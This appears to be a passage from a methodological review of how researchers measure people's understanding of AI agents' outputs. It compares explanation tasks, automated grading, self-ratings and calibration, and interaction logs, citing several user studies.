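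The level for the long explanation is more debatable. *ReDefining Code Comprehension* (2025) describes a version of the scale with extra categories for answers that reach a level but contain errors. A coder could classify the long explanation as multistructural with errors. These categories are useful because a person who describes most of the steps but gets two wrong knows more than one who has no idea.

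The level method needs one change before researchers use it for AI outputs. In a plain-English task, the student isn't told what the code is for, and the function has an uninformative name such as "foo", so the student has to work out its purpose from the code. But the analyst asked for revenue by region herself, so she could say "it totals revenue by region" without opening the sheet. For her, the top level should require her to explain how the steps produce the totals, including any place where the result differs from what she asked for.

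For most studies of oversight, scoring against the reference account gives the best main score, because someone who has to approve a sheet mainly needs to be right about it. The researcher can weight the account's points by how much they matter. A level adds information about whether the person sees how the points connect. The count is useful mainly as a measure of how much people said.

### Grading plain-English explanations by machine

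*A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (Qiao, Shihab and Hundhausen, 2025) reports that the most popular way to measure how well people understand code is to ask them for information about a program. Plain-English tasks do this with large numbers of people. Because marking by hand is slow, computing educators have tried several kinds of automatic grading and measured how well each agrees with human markers.

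Smith and Zilles had GPT-4 write a function from each student's explanation alone, then tested the function. An explanation counted as correct if its function passed every test. Across 6,380 answers to 42 questions, this method agreed moderately with human graders (a kappa of 0.58). Most disagreements were over answers that the method marked correct and the graders marked wrong, usually because the answers were accurate but too literal. For code that averages a list, for example, the graders would reject an answer that described dividing the list's total by its length without mentioning an average.

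Whether that leniency is a fault depends on what the score is for. A teacher may want the word "average", but an analyst who can say exactly which quantity a formula divides by which is well placed to check it. The method would also work for spreadsheets. A model could rebuild a formula from the participant's explanation, and the researcher could change some rows and compare the totals from the original and rebuilt formulas. The totals would differ if the participant had wrongly said that the SUMIF counts orders. But a capable model might fill in what a vague explanation left out, and the participant would then get credit for details the model had supplied.

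To detect the level of an explanation, Smith and colleagues had GPT-4o match each part of a student's answer to the lines of code it described. A student who writes "it adds up the positive numbers" describes the whole function in one segment, whereas one who starts with "set x to zero" and works through the loop produces several. More segments therefore indicate a lower level, the reverse of the PISTA score. With a suitable cut-off, the method agreed with human labels on 81% of answers (a kappa of 0.61). Two human coders had reached kappas of 0.80 and 0.83 on the two questions they both labelled. The segment counts for the two levels overlapped a lot, which limits how well any cut-off can work.

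The same study shows how a prompt can distort the segment count. The instructors had told students to describe the function's inputs, and the model treated these descriptions as separate segments. With a cut-off of one segment, agreement was 68%, but it rose to 81% once the researchers removed the segments about inputs.

Other graders judge the answer directly. *Evaluating AI models for Autograding Explain in Plain English Questions* (2025) compared several on 3,064 answers to 17 questions and found that most were right 86–88% of the time. GPT-4 with a few marked examples took the least human effort, while classifiers trained on marked answers were the most accurate. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) tested models on 1,200 answers and found that a detailed rubric improved every model's agreement with human graders. The best model reached an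 intraclass correlation of 0.888. Agreement was highest on the least cognitively demanding questions, so a grader that does well on "which function did it use?" may do worse on "why do these orders drop out?"

Language models can also give credit for the right vocabulary when understanding is missing. When Mixtral graded middle-school science answers, it often treated keywords as evidence that the student understood the topic, according to the University of Georgia's *AI may speed up the grading process for teachers* (2025). A participant who says "SUMIF", "duplicates" and "region" in a muddled sentence might get a high score from such a grader. Asking the model to identify what is missing or wrong, instead of giving a mark, may help. Oli, Banjade and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Gaps and Misconceptions in Students' Code Explanations?*, found that models did this better after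 training on examples than with prompting alone.

Many of these figures come from models several generations old, and newer ones may well grade better. Researchers still have to check their chosen model on the explanations they are scoring, and on more than a few of them. In *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026), the grader's developers aimed for at least 80% accuracy on at least 20 student answers per question. But if a grader gets 16 out of 20 right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%.

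### What else can move the score

Some people talk more than others, which may raise their scores. In the examinations by Sarne and colleagues, students who typed more words scored higher, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.44 across three exercises. Part of this may be fair, since someone who understands more has more to say. The scores were unrelated to the quality of the students' code but rose with their average grades in other courses (a correlation of 0.42 on the main exercise). Controlling for length reduced that correlation only to 0.35, so wordiness did not account for most of it. But no human examiner checked the scores, and students with good grades may also be better at writing explanations. Researchers can check for the influence of talkativeness by comparing scores with word counts, and by having each person explain something unrelated to see how much they usually say.

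People can also repeat what the interface told them. The coders in *Explaining Code with a Purpose* had to deal with students who recited the code or copied parts of it without showing that they understood it. An AI agent gives people more to copy because it often describes its work in fluent English. Two signs of copying are phrases that match the screen and an explanation that fails when the researcher asks about a case the screen didn't cover. If coders have marked which segments were on the screen, the researcher can calculate the score with and without them. An advantage that disappears without those segments may have come from the on-screen text.

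Prior knowledge is harder to detect, because it produces explanations that are correct and in the person's own words. An experienced accountant, for example, can describe how a revenue sheet works before seeing it. Nisbett and Wilson argued against self-reports partly on the grounds that people were no more accurate about the causes of their own behaviour than outside observers who could only guess. To check for prior knowledge, a researcher can make a similar comparison by showing a few people with experience like the participants' the request and the original data, but not the agent's work, and asking them to explain what the agent probably did. Any point they regularly get right is weak evidence that a participant understood the output.

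Finally, people may know things that they can't put into words. Ericsson and Simon explain that a practiced task no longer leaves its intermediate steps in short-term memory, so an expert may have less to report than a novice. In one early experiment they describe, people solved a mechanical puzzle several times but could only sketchily explain how. Signs of this problem are a low explanation score from someone who corrects the sheet easily, or a wrong rule from someone who predicts its results well. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's advice that a protocol, the record of what someone said, is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". A missing explanation is therefore weaker evidence about someone's understanding than a correct one.

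### When explaining changes what people understand

Asking the analyst to explain her sheet may itself make her notice that some orders are missing. This reactivity is large enough that teachers use explanation to teach. In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (1994), Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues asked 14 eighth-grade students to explain to themselves each line of a passage about the human circulatory system, while ten others read the passage twice. The students who explained improved more between tests given before and after the reading. Those who explained the most all ended up with a correct model of the system, though they may also have been the stronger students.

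Later research supports the main result. *Inducing Self-Explanation* (Bisra, Liu and colleagues, 2018) combined 69 comparisons between learners who were prompted to explain and learners who were not. On average, the prompts improved learning by 0.55 standard deviations. The studies looked at people trying to learn, so the effect may differ for someone checking an agent's work.

Thinking aloud seems to affect performance much less than explaining does. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011), in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive to Be Valid?*, reviewed 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. Thinking aloud had almost no average effect on performance (a correlation of −0.03), whereas describing or explaining one's thoughts improved it. Ericsson and Simon had predicted this, though Ericsson also co-wrote the review. On some tasks, thinking aloud has changed people's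 accuracy, including simple addition and choosing between two gambles.

If participants explain an output before taking a criterion test on it, the test measures what they understand after explaining. This could hide a real difference between two interfaces, because explaining gives people who barely looked at the sheet a second chance to work it out. Explaining can also affect later tasks. Ericsson and Simon warn that people may change how they work once they know what the researcher will ask. In the PISTA study, participants explained the agent's work after each task, so by the second task they had reason to expect the question and could prepare. Counterbalancing spreads this effect across both systems, but the second task still shows how people behave when they expect to explain.

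The simplest precaution is to give the criterion test before asking for the explanation, with questions that don't reveal where the errors are. Self-ratings should also come before the explanation, because they tend to fall once people have tried to explain. In a larger study, the researcher can randomly assign half the participants to explain before the test and the rest to explain after it. The difference between the two groups' test scores shows how much people learned from explaining.

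## Asking people to rate their own understanding

A researcher can ask the analyst how well she thinks she understands her sheet, instead of asking her to explain it. She can answer in a few seconds, and nobody has to code a transcript. It is harder to work out what she had in mind when she chose her number, and how well she judges her own understanding.

### Wording the items

An analyst who agrees that "I understand how the agent works" may be thinking of the agent in general, her own sheet, or just which buttons to press. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that English uses the same words for these different meanings. Someone trying to pair a phone with a speaker who asks "How does this work?" wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. People who half understand a mechanism may therefore answer the easier question of whether they can use the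 system. They rate their understanding lower when the wording directs them to the mechanism, as the paper's title states.

A questionnaire item for a study of outputs should name the output and ask how the system produced it. The items below are invented, but most questionnaires contain similar ones.

| Item | What a high rating could mean |
|---|---|
| "I understand the agent." | She can use it, knows how it usually behaves, or knows what it did here. |
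| "The agent's summary was clear." | She could follow the text, whether or not it was true. |
| "I trust the totals." | She expects them to be right, perhaps without having checked. |
| "The sheet was easy to check." | Checking took little effort, perhaps because she did little of it. |
| "I know how the agent calculated the northern total." | She believes she understands this part of the output. |

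Only the last item is about understanding the output. It also lets a researcher follow up with a test question about the same total. But it should not be so specific that it gives away the answer, as "I know which orders the northern total leaves out" would.

### Satisfaction and effort

Researchers often ask about satisfaction, trust and ease in the same questionnaire. This does no harm if they report the answers separately, but averaging them into a single score can hide the difference between a helpful system and a pleasant one.

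*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested whether ratings could distinguish useful explanations from empty ones. In the study, 189 people chose at what age fictional Americans should start claiming Social Security, the state pension, to receive the most money over their lifetimes. Everyone practised on ten cases, saw the correct answer after each, and then took a test of ten more.

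During practice, a third of the participants also read useful explanations from an "AI agent", whose messages the researchers had written. One explanation was that a person with a long lifespan should file later to increase the monthly payments. Another third read empty explanations, for example that filing at 70 produces the most benefits for this individual in the long run. The rest read no explanations.

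In the test, people who had read useful explanations missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years for those who had read empty ones (p = 0.0025) and 2.87 years for those who had read none. The advantage of useful explanations over none is less certain, because it was significant for the bonuses people earned for accuracy (p = 0.036) but not for their errors (p = 0.07). Yet the two groups that had read explanations rated their satisfaction with the agent within half a point of each other on a seven-point scale.

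Shymanski and colleagues conclude that researchers should not rely on ratings without an objective measure, but their results also show how much the wording matters. The items on satisfaction with the agent asked whether people enjoyed it, were satisfied with its explanations and found the collaboration enjoyable. The answers were almost unrelated to test error (a correlation of −0.07). People with smaller errors did give higher ratings when asked whether the practice had prepared them for the test (a correlation with error of −0.39) and whether the explanations had helped them understand (−0.32).

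These correlations may be partly due to timing, though, because people filled in the questionnaire after a test that showed them their error on every answer. Someone who had just seen that they missed the best age by six years could report that the practice prepared them badly without any special insight into their own understanding.

Extra effort can lower people's ratings of an AI system even when their work improves. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) had 297 people write two business briefs with an AI model. For the first brief, about half of them used panels that made them specify their goals and break the task into parts before the AI wrote a draft. A language model scored their briefs 0.29 standard deviations higher, and human raters who read a sample also preferred them. But these writers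 rated the AI 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale and felt less in control.

The lower ratings were not necessarily mistaken. Writers with the panels spent about 28 minutes on the brief, compared with 16 without them, and might reasonably think less of a slower tool. They had also used only one version of the tool for that brief, so they couldn't know that the panels had improved their work. Kewenig and colleagues did not ask how well people understood the briefs, so we can't tell from the study whether effort also lowers self-rated understanding. But the results are a reason to keep helpfulness ratings out of an understanding score.

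In the same study, writers who had used the panels reported breaking the task into smaller steps but not setting clearer goals. Yet when they wrote the second brief without the panels, their prompts were better than the other group's in both respects. Kewenig and colleagues suggest that breaking up a task leaves a visible trace, such as a list of parts, whereas a clearer goal may just feel like knowing what one wants. Similarly, the analyst might remember opening six formulas in a spreadsheet but not notice that she now better understands what the agent was trying to do.

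### When to ask

A single rating at the end of a session combines everything the person saw, weighted by what they remember. Rating each output separately shows which ones people found hard to understand, which a single rating would hide. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) asked 128 people to rate their understanding after each of seven visual explanations of AI predictions. The average was 4.26 out of 5 for a short biography with the influential words highlighted, but 3.32 for a "beeswarm" plot, which shows how each input affected predictions across a whole dataset.

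Asking people to rate their understanding after every output may lead them to expect the question and check the next output more carefully than they would at work. This is probably acceptable in a short study. In a long one, the researcher can ask after a few outputs chosen at random.

Researchers should ask for the rating before both the explanation and the criterion test. They can ask again after the test to learn how people judge themselves then, but they should treat the second rating as a separate measure and withhold the test results until people have given it.

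### Existing scales

Many researchers use an existing questionnaire instead of writing their own. XAI researchers often use the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which Robert Hoffman and colleagues published in 2018. It covers, among other things, whether an explanation is understandable and meets the user's needs. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers often use the scale to measure subjective understanding. But *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 97 user studies, lists it under usability, alongside questionnaires about workload and ease of use.

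The main problem with using the scale to study outputs is that its items are about the AI's explanation, not the output. Replacing "explanation" with "spreadsheet" in each item would produce a new scale, and the evidence for the old one might not apply to it.

That evidence is also limited. Shymanski and colleagues report that the scale's developers calculated a content validity ratio for nine questions. To do this, researchers ask experts whether each question is essential to what the scale is supposed to measure. If n out of N experts think it is, the ratio is:

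CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

A question that 9 of 12 experts consider essential would have a content validity ratio of (9 − 6) / 6 = 0.5. A high ratio means experts think the question belongs in the scale. Researchers still have to compare the ratings with a criterion test to find out whether people who give high ratings actually understand more.

Consistent self-ratings do not show that people understand what they are rating. In the study by Truss and colleagues, people who gave high ratings in one scenario tended to give them in the others (Cronbach's alpha was 0.81, where 1 would mean perfect consistency). They may have been good at reading charts, or they may just tend to agree with statements. There is some evidence of a tendency to agree, because people who found the AI's explanations more helpful also rated their understanding higher overall, but their ratings did not rise any more than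 other people's when they saw the explanations. When two systems are being compared, having each person rate both, as Sabouri and colleagues did, removes much of the effect of such habits.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

Many people believe they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described this in 2002 and called it the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* sets out their procedure:

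1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener.
3. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step explanation in which each step caused the next.
4. They answered a question that required them to understand the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
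5. They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

In several versions of this experiment, people rated their understanding lower after explaining than before. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as capital cities), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta). Other researchers have since found the illusion in children and experts. How the agent produced a total is a mechanism, so the analyst's first rating of her understanding is likely to be too high.

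AI systems may make the illusion stronger. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, a 2026 essay, suggests that people may feel they know what they could easily get from a search engine or an AI. An analyst with an "Ask" button beside her spreadsheet might rate her understanding of the formula highly because she could ask about it, even if she never does.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, found a similar drop in ratings with AI explanations. They studied 40 people in moderated sessions and 107 crowd workers online. Participants used a spreadsheet-like interface based on SHAP, a method that divides a prediction into contributions from each input. People without technical training tried to work out how the whole model behaved from explanations of single predictions. They rated their own understanding lower after the researchers examined it.

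A researcher could use the same procedure with the analyst, asking her to rate her understanding, explain the sheet and then rate her understanding again. The size of the drop gives only a rough idea of how inflated her first rating was, because she might rate herself too low after struggling to find the right words. In Rozenblit and Keil's procedure, participants had also read an expert's explanation, which could make their own seem inadequate even if it was correct. Only a criterion test can show which rating was closer to her actual understanding.

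### Higher ratings without a test

The study by Truss and colleagues measured perceived understanding but had no comprehension test. Participants saw each of the seven visualisations twice, once alone and once with a text about it written by a language model. With the text, their average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and their trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01.

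Ratings of understanding rose in all seven scenarios and in a separate study of 63 people who read texts by an older language model. This is good evidence that such texts make people feel they understand more. People whose ratings rose most also tended to report the largest increases in trust. In a statistical model, the rise in perceived understanding accounted for 0.24 of the 0.26-point rise in trust.

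But Truss and colleagues acknowledge two possible explanations for their results. The texts may have helped people understand the visualisations, or the texts may have sounded logical enough to create an illusion of understanding and make the predictions seem more credible.

Some details of the study make the illusion a serious possibility. The researchers told the language model to include accuracy improvements where available. In one scenario, a heatmap marked a suspected fault on a circuit board, and the text added that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That figure could increase trust without helping anyone read the heatmap. People also spent only about 5% longer on pages with text, a difference that could be due to chance, so they may have skimmed the text or looked less closely at the visualisation.

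The question's wording adds to the uncertainty, because it asked about the model but four of the seven visualisations explained only a single prediction. Ratings rose about as much for these (0.36 points) as for those that described the whole model (0.32 points). If people had taken the question literally, explanations of the whole model might have raised ratings more.

Truss and colleagues could have helped to separate the two explanations by asking one question with a right answer after each visualisation. For a chart of a patient's mortality risk, for example, they could have asked which input raised the prediction most. They do recommend comprehension checks and error-detection tasks for high-stakes uses.

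Earlier studies also suggest that ratings alone are not enough to measure understanding. In the research that Rong and colleagues surveyed, explanations improved subjective understanding but had mixed effects on objective understanding. Of the 22 studies they list that measured subjective understanding, only nine also measured objective understanding.

### The shifting yardstick

Ratings can also stay the same or fall when people learn something. In 2019, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues tested ways of explaining a university admissions algorithm to non-experts. "White-box" explanations, which show the algorithm's inner workings, improved people's objective understanding but not their ratings of it. In later accounts of the study, Xuan and colleagues report that the ratings did not increase, while Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Better Together?*, report that they decreased. Both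 groups suggest that the amount of information may have overwhelmed people.

Schmude and colleagues found a further explanation in their own study of 43 people without AI expertise, 12 of whom took part alone and the rest in groups. Everyone read a mock newspaper article about an algorithm, developed for Austria's public employment agency, that predicts job-seekers' chances of finding work. They rated their understanding from 1 to 5, then had 40 minutes with 36 short explanations on paper while also working on four tasks. Afterwards they rated their understanding again.

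Twenty people gave the same rating both times, 12 rated themselves higher the second time and 11 lower. The average rose only from 3.56 to 3.58. Yet participants said in interviews that their understanding had improved. One participant who chose 4 both times described their later understanding as "much more informed now than the first superficial one".

Schmude and colleagues think that people judged themselves by a higher standard as they learned more. After reading the article, they counted being able to follow a page of news as a good understanding. When they saw the list of 36 explanations, they realised how much they didn't know. They filled some of the gaps but knew they wouldn't have time for the rest, and their second rating took this into account.

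Most of the evidence that people learned more is self-reported. The researchers set the tasks only once, when people had the explanations, so there was no earlier score to compare with. Some of the unchanged ratings may have been accurate, but the second rating was a poor guide to performance. One person whose rating stayed at 4 solved one of the four tasks, while another whose rating fell from 4 to 2 solved three. People who worked alone generally solved more tasks than those in groups, but the ratings did not reflect this.

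Self-ratings can also distort a comparison between two interfaces, because people rate their understanding against how much they think there is to understand. An analyst who sees every formula knows how many there are, while one who sees only a tidy summary may think she has understood nearly everything. Both might rate their understanding a 5, even though the one who saw the formulas understood more.

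Schmude and colleagues propose also asking people how much information they feel they currently have about the system, which would help to show whether their standard for understanding has changed. At the end of a study, researchers can also ask people how well they now think they understood the output at the start. People then judge both moments by the same standard, although those who expect to have improved may lower their estimate of where they began. Specific items help too, because "I know how the agent calculated the northern total" leaves less room for a changing standard than "I understand the sheet".

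### Calculating calibration

To find out whether people are over-confident or under-confident, researchers need confidence and accuracy on the same scale. They can't subtract a test score of 70% from a rating of 6 out of 7, because a 6 doesn't mean that the person expects to answer 86% of the questions correctly. Instead, they can ask people after each test question how likely their answer is to be right, from 0% to 100%. Then:

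calibration error = average confidence − average accuracy

A positive result means people are overconfident, and a negative result means they are underconfident. Suppose 20 people use each of two interfaces and then answer the same ten questions about a revenue sheet.

| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Average self-rating (out of 7) | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Average confidence | 70% | 70% |
| Average accuracy | 50% | 90% |
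| Calibration error | +20 points | −20 points |

People who used interface A got half the questions wrong and were overconfident by 20 points, while people who used interface B knew far more than they thought. A researcher who looked only at self-ratings or confidence would find no difference between the interfaces.

Averages can also hide these errors. If the researcher combined the two groups, average confidence and average accuracy would both be 70%, and calibration would look perfect. The same can happen within a single group if some people are over-confident and others under-confident. The researcher should calculate the error for each person and report how widely the errors vary. The average size of the errors, ignoring plus or minus signs, shows how far off people typically were.

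Some questions may produce much more over-confidence than others. Xuan and colleagues asked 200 people to judge statements about explanations of machine-learning models. Some statements concerned information that the explanation gave, and others concerned information that it left out. When the explanation gave the information, people who judged the statement correctly were more confident than those who got it wrong. When the information was missing, people who wrongly read it into the explanation were more confident than those who recognised that the explanation didn't provide it.

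A test for the analyst should therefore include questions about information missing from the sheet. For example, the sheet may not show whether the original list of orders was complete. The researcher can then compare the analyst's confidence in her right and wrong answers for each type of question.

The choice of questions also affects this error. Harder questions would lower accuracy, and confidence might not fall by as much, so an error of +20 points depends on how hard the questions are as well as how well people judge their own understanding. Two interfaces can be compared only if people answer the same questions, or equally difficult ones. People get about half of true-or-false questions right by guessing, so the confidence scale for those questions should start at 50%.

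Test questions can also make people realise what they don't know, so the researcher can measure their confidence before the test by asking how many of ten questions about the sheet they expect to answer correctly. Comparing this forecast with their score gives a second estimate of calibration.

Researchers sometimes sort people by test score and report that the weakest were the most over-confident. This pattern, known as the Dunning–Kruger effect, is partly due to regression to the mean, as *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* notes, though how much is still in dispute. Some people get a low score partly through bad luck, which makes their confidence look too high. To reduce this effect, researchers can sort people by their scores on half of the questions and measure calibration on the other half.

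### The case for self-ratings

Speith and colleagues would exclude self-ratings as evidence of ability, and the results above support that position. But self-ratings are easy to collect, and they have other uses. Truss and colleagues gathered nearly 1,800 ratings of understanding from 128 people. An organisation can also collect them during ordinary work, where nobody has prepared an answer key. A sudden drop in ratings for one kind of spreadsheet can then hint at where to run a proper test.

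Ratings also record how people feel, which affects what they do next. Kewenig and colleagues argue that people will probably turn down an optional tool that feels unhelpful, even if it would improve their work. To find out why an analyst signed a faulty sheet without checking it, a researcher needs the analyst's rating as well as her test score.

Ratings do sometimes track performance. When Wu and colleagues added a diagram of an agent's steps, ratings and test scores rose together. Shymanski and colleagues cite evidence that ratings are more informative when they come from experts in the task, so an experienced analyst's rating may be a better guide than a crowd worker's. But in their own study, the strongest correlation between ratings and errors was −0.39, so ratings accounted for only about 15% of the variation in errors. A correlation of that size can be useful for comparing large groups,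 but it is too weak for a manager to use in judging whether one analyst understands the sheet she is about to sign.

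## Reading understanding from interaction logs

Collecting an interaction log takes none of the analyst's time and doesn't depend on how well she judges or explains her own understanding. But the log records only what she did. If she clicked on the northern total and stayed there for 40 seconds, she may have been tracing the formula back to the orders or reading a message on her phone.

### From an event to a claim

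Educational researchers face the same problem, because computer-based tests can record clicks as well as answers. Goldhammer and Zehner (2017), in *What to make of and how to interpret process data*, distinguish the events in a log, the behaviour they reflect and the mental process behind that behaviour. In one of their examples, the log records when someone clicked "next", the behaviour is answering faster than some threshold, and the process is not trying. A researcher who has only the clicks must justify inferring fast answers from the clicks and lack of effort from the fast answers.

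Goldhammer and Zehner advise researchers to start from the claim they want to make and design the task and the log around it. Suppose the claim is that the analyst checked how the agent calculated the regional totals. The researcher could proceed like this:

1. State the behaviour that the claim predicts. Someone who checks a total should compare its formula with the orders it adds up.
2. Choose events that would record this behaviour, such as selecting the total and then going to the list of orders.
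3. Define the indicator. Here it could be the share of regional totals for which she went from the formula to the orders within a minute.
4. Look for other causes of the same events and try to rule them out. She might have passed through the cell on her way to another one, so visits shorter than three seconds might not count.
5. Validate the indicator against evidence from outside the log.

The same click can mean different things at different moments. If the analyst selects the northern total just after the agent has changed it, she is probably checking it. If she selects it just before making it bold, she is probably formatting. In *From byproduct to design factor*, Goldhammer, Hahnel and colleagues therefore translate raw events into meaningful units of behaviour before combining them into an indicator, and they consider context essential for reducing ambiguity. The log should record what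 was on the screen at each event and whether the person or the tool triggered it.

Researchers can validate an indicator with correlations or experiments. Goldhammer and Zehner point out that if very fast answers show that people aren't trying, those answers should be right only about as often as guesses, and they should be less common when the test matters to the people taking it. Similarly, analysts who compare more formulas with the orders should do better on questions about the totals. The researcher could also tell half the participants that they will have to defend the totals to a manager. If the indicator doesn't rise in that group, it may be measuring something else, such as how people like to scroll. A few think-aloud sessions would also help, because what people say is usually less ambiguous than how long they pause.

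The researcher should define the indicator before looking at the test scores, because a log can yield dozens of counts and times. If a researcher tries 40 that are unrelated to understanding, about two will probably still pass the usual 5% significance threshold.

### A study with logs, ratings and a test

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) collected logs, self-ratings and test scores from the same people. In the study, 54 computer science students built a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses, played on a five-by-five board with two symbols per turn. Half worked with an agent that edited their files directly, showed each edit so they could accept or reject it, and summarised its work. The others used a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

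The students first took a 12-question quiz to measure their background in web programming. They then had 50 minutes to build the page, and the researchers didn't mention that a test would follow. Afterwards the students answered 12 questions that a language model had tailored to each person's own code. They could see only the snippets included in the questions. Finally, they had 20 minutes to extend their page with a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button. Everyone used the chatbot for this part.

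Agent users built a more accurate page in less time, but averaged about 67% on the comprehension questions, compared with 84% for chatbot users. The gap varied by type of question.

| Type of question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
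| What would happen if this piece of code changed? | 74% | 75% |

The largest gap between the two groups was in recognising snippets of their own code, which is easier for people who typed it. Remembering exact wording matters little to someone who can open the file. The two groups did equally well at predicting the effect of a change, which is closer to what an overseer needs. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the page behaved but not its code. The gap in explaining what a piece of code was for is better evidence of weaker understanding than the recognition gap, because participants had the code in front of them.

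Agent users extended their pages about as well as chatbot users. According to the researchers' statistical model, starting with better code raised agent users' scores on the extension by about 18 percentage points, while their weaker comprehension lowered them by about 20 points. A log of only how much of the extension people completed would not have shown either effect.

The researchers also compared how agent users reviewed edits with how well they understood their code.

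| What the user did with the agent's edits | Users | Comprehension | Background quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent another prompt, which accepted them automatically | 6 | 0.615 | 0.603 |
| Changed them by hand or rejected them | 15 | 0.661 | 0.682 |
| Accepted all files at once | 20 | 0.664 | 0.669 |
| Accepted each file separately | 7 | 0.777 | 0.714 |

These results don't establish that reviewing files one by one helps people understand them. The groups at the two extremes had only six and seven people, and someone who reviewed edits in several ways appears in several rows. The people who accepted each file separately also already knew more about web programming.

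Balepur and colleagues therefore ran a regression that controlled for background, and automatic acceptance was still associated with lower comprehension. The coefficient for background suggests that the difference in prior knowledge would explain about a third of the gap between the top and bottom rows. Careful review could explain some of the rest, but the paper gives no margin of error for these estimates. Automatic acceptance also made up only about 5% of review actions, so the study provides little evidence about people who accept everything automatically.

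The self-ratings tracked comprehension more closely than those in most of the studies described so far. After submitting their page, students rated their agreement with "I understand how my code works", and these ratings accounted for about 33% of the variation in comprehension scores. In the study by Shymanski and colleagues, the best rating accounted for only about 15%. One reason may be that the statement was about the student's own code.

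But the 33% comes from both groups combined. Agent users rated their understanding lower and also scored lower, which would produce a correlation even if nobody could tell whether they understood more than others in their group. Calculating the correlation within each group would show how much of it remains. Ratings of how easily people could add features to their code accounted for about 20% of the variation in how well they extended it.

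### Opposite readings of the same event

Most logged events can indicate either understanding or a lack of it. The table gives both readings of each event.

| Event | If she understands | If she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Spends a long time on a step | She is working through the formula. | She is stuck, or has stopped working. |
| Opens the AI's explanation | She is comparing it with the formula. | She can't follow the formula and takes the explanation on trust. |
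| Asks a question | She has noticed something odd. | She doesn't know where to start. |
| Edits the sheet | She knows what is wrong and fixes it. | She tries changes until the total looks right. |
| Accepts a change | She has checked it and agrees. | She wants to get to the next step. |
| Catches an error | She knew what the total should be. | The error was obvious, or the tool pointed it out. |

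Time is easy to log but hard to interpret. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 developers completed two programming tasks with a Python library they had never used. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI, and the people who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. The quiz measured what people had learned about the library, so it is only indirect evidence of how well they understood their own programs.

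People without AI spent more time actively coding and scored higher on the quiz than people with AI, but within each group, those who spent more time coding scored lower. Shen and Tamkin attribute the pattern within groups to experienced programmers, who already knew more and needed less time. A researcher who combined the groups could therefore mistake a long coding time for a sign of understanding.

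A gap in the log can also mean that someone was thinking carefully. Some of Shen and Tamkin's participants spent up to six minutes writing a single question for the assistant, and the recordings show people rereading the instructions and rewriting what they had typed. A log of sent messages would have shown none of this. Zhu, Weatherwax and colleagues (*HARP*, 2026) describe a research platform that also records pauses and deletions while people write prompts. They warn that typing habits differ so much between people that keystrokes alone may be an unreliable sign of effort.

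Spending more time reading an AI's responses does not necessarily indicate better understanding either. In an experiment by Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2026), 15 graduate students added features to an unfamiliar web application, first without the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and then with it. Their code passed more automated tests with Copilot, but their comprehension scores were about the same. The seven students who understood the code least spent 24% of their Copilot session viewing its responses, compared with 8% for the other eight. Those seven may have been relying on Copilot because they were already struggling.

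People can read an AI system's output closely and still understand very little of it. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals at a technology company had 30 minutes to work with an AI agent on a model that predicts which employees will leave. One designer tried to read the work line by line and read most of the agent's response aloud. She produced a complete analysis but scored zero on the researchers' questions about it. Another participant said she "cannot really pick out issues, but I will keep reading". An interaction log would probably have shown both as highly engaged.

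The content of a question is more informative than the number of questions. In Balepur and colleagues' study, the six agent users who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 63.5% on comprehension, the lowest of the four prompting groups. People who copied the task instructions into their prompts averaged 65.4%, although the paper's summary describes them as the lowest-scoring group. The two-point difference means little with so few people. The nine who translated the instructions into code terms, such as by naming the HTML tag they wanted, averaged 74.3%. Writing such prompts may have helped them understand the code, or they may have written them that way because they already understood it.

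The number of edits is also a poor guide to understanding. Some of Shen and Tamkin's participants pasted the AI's code while others typed it, and their quiz scores did not differ notably. Typing produces many more events but doesn't necessarily require more thought. In Balepur and colleagues' study, agent users who changed or rejected edits understood their code no better on average than those who accepted all files at once. It helps to log what happens after each edit. An analyst who corrects one formula and moves on probably knew what was wrong, whereas one who tries five versions may have been guessing.

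Acceptances can mislead because of how the interface works. In the website study, an edit counted as automatically accepted if the user sent another prompt without clicking a button. Someone who read every line of an edit and then asked for an improvement would have produced the same event as someone who hadn't looked. The researcher could tell them apart more easily by also recording which parts of the edit appeared on screen and for how long.

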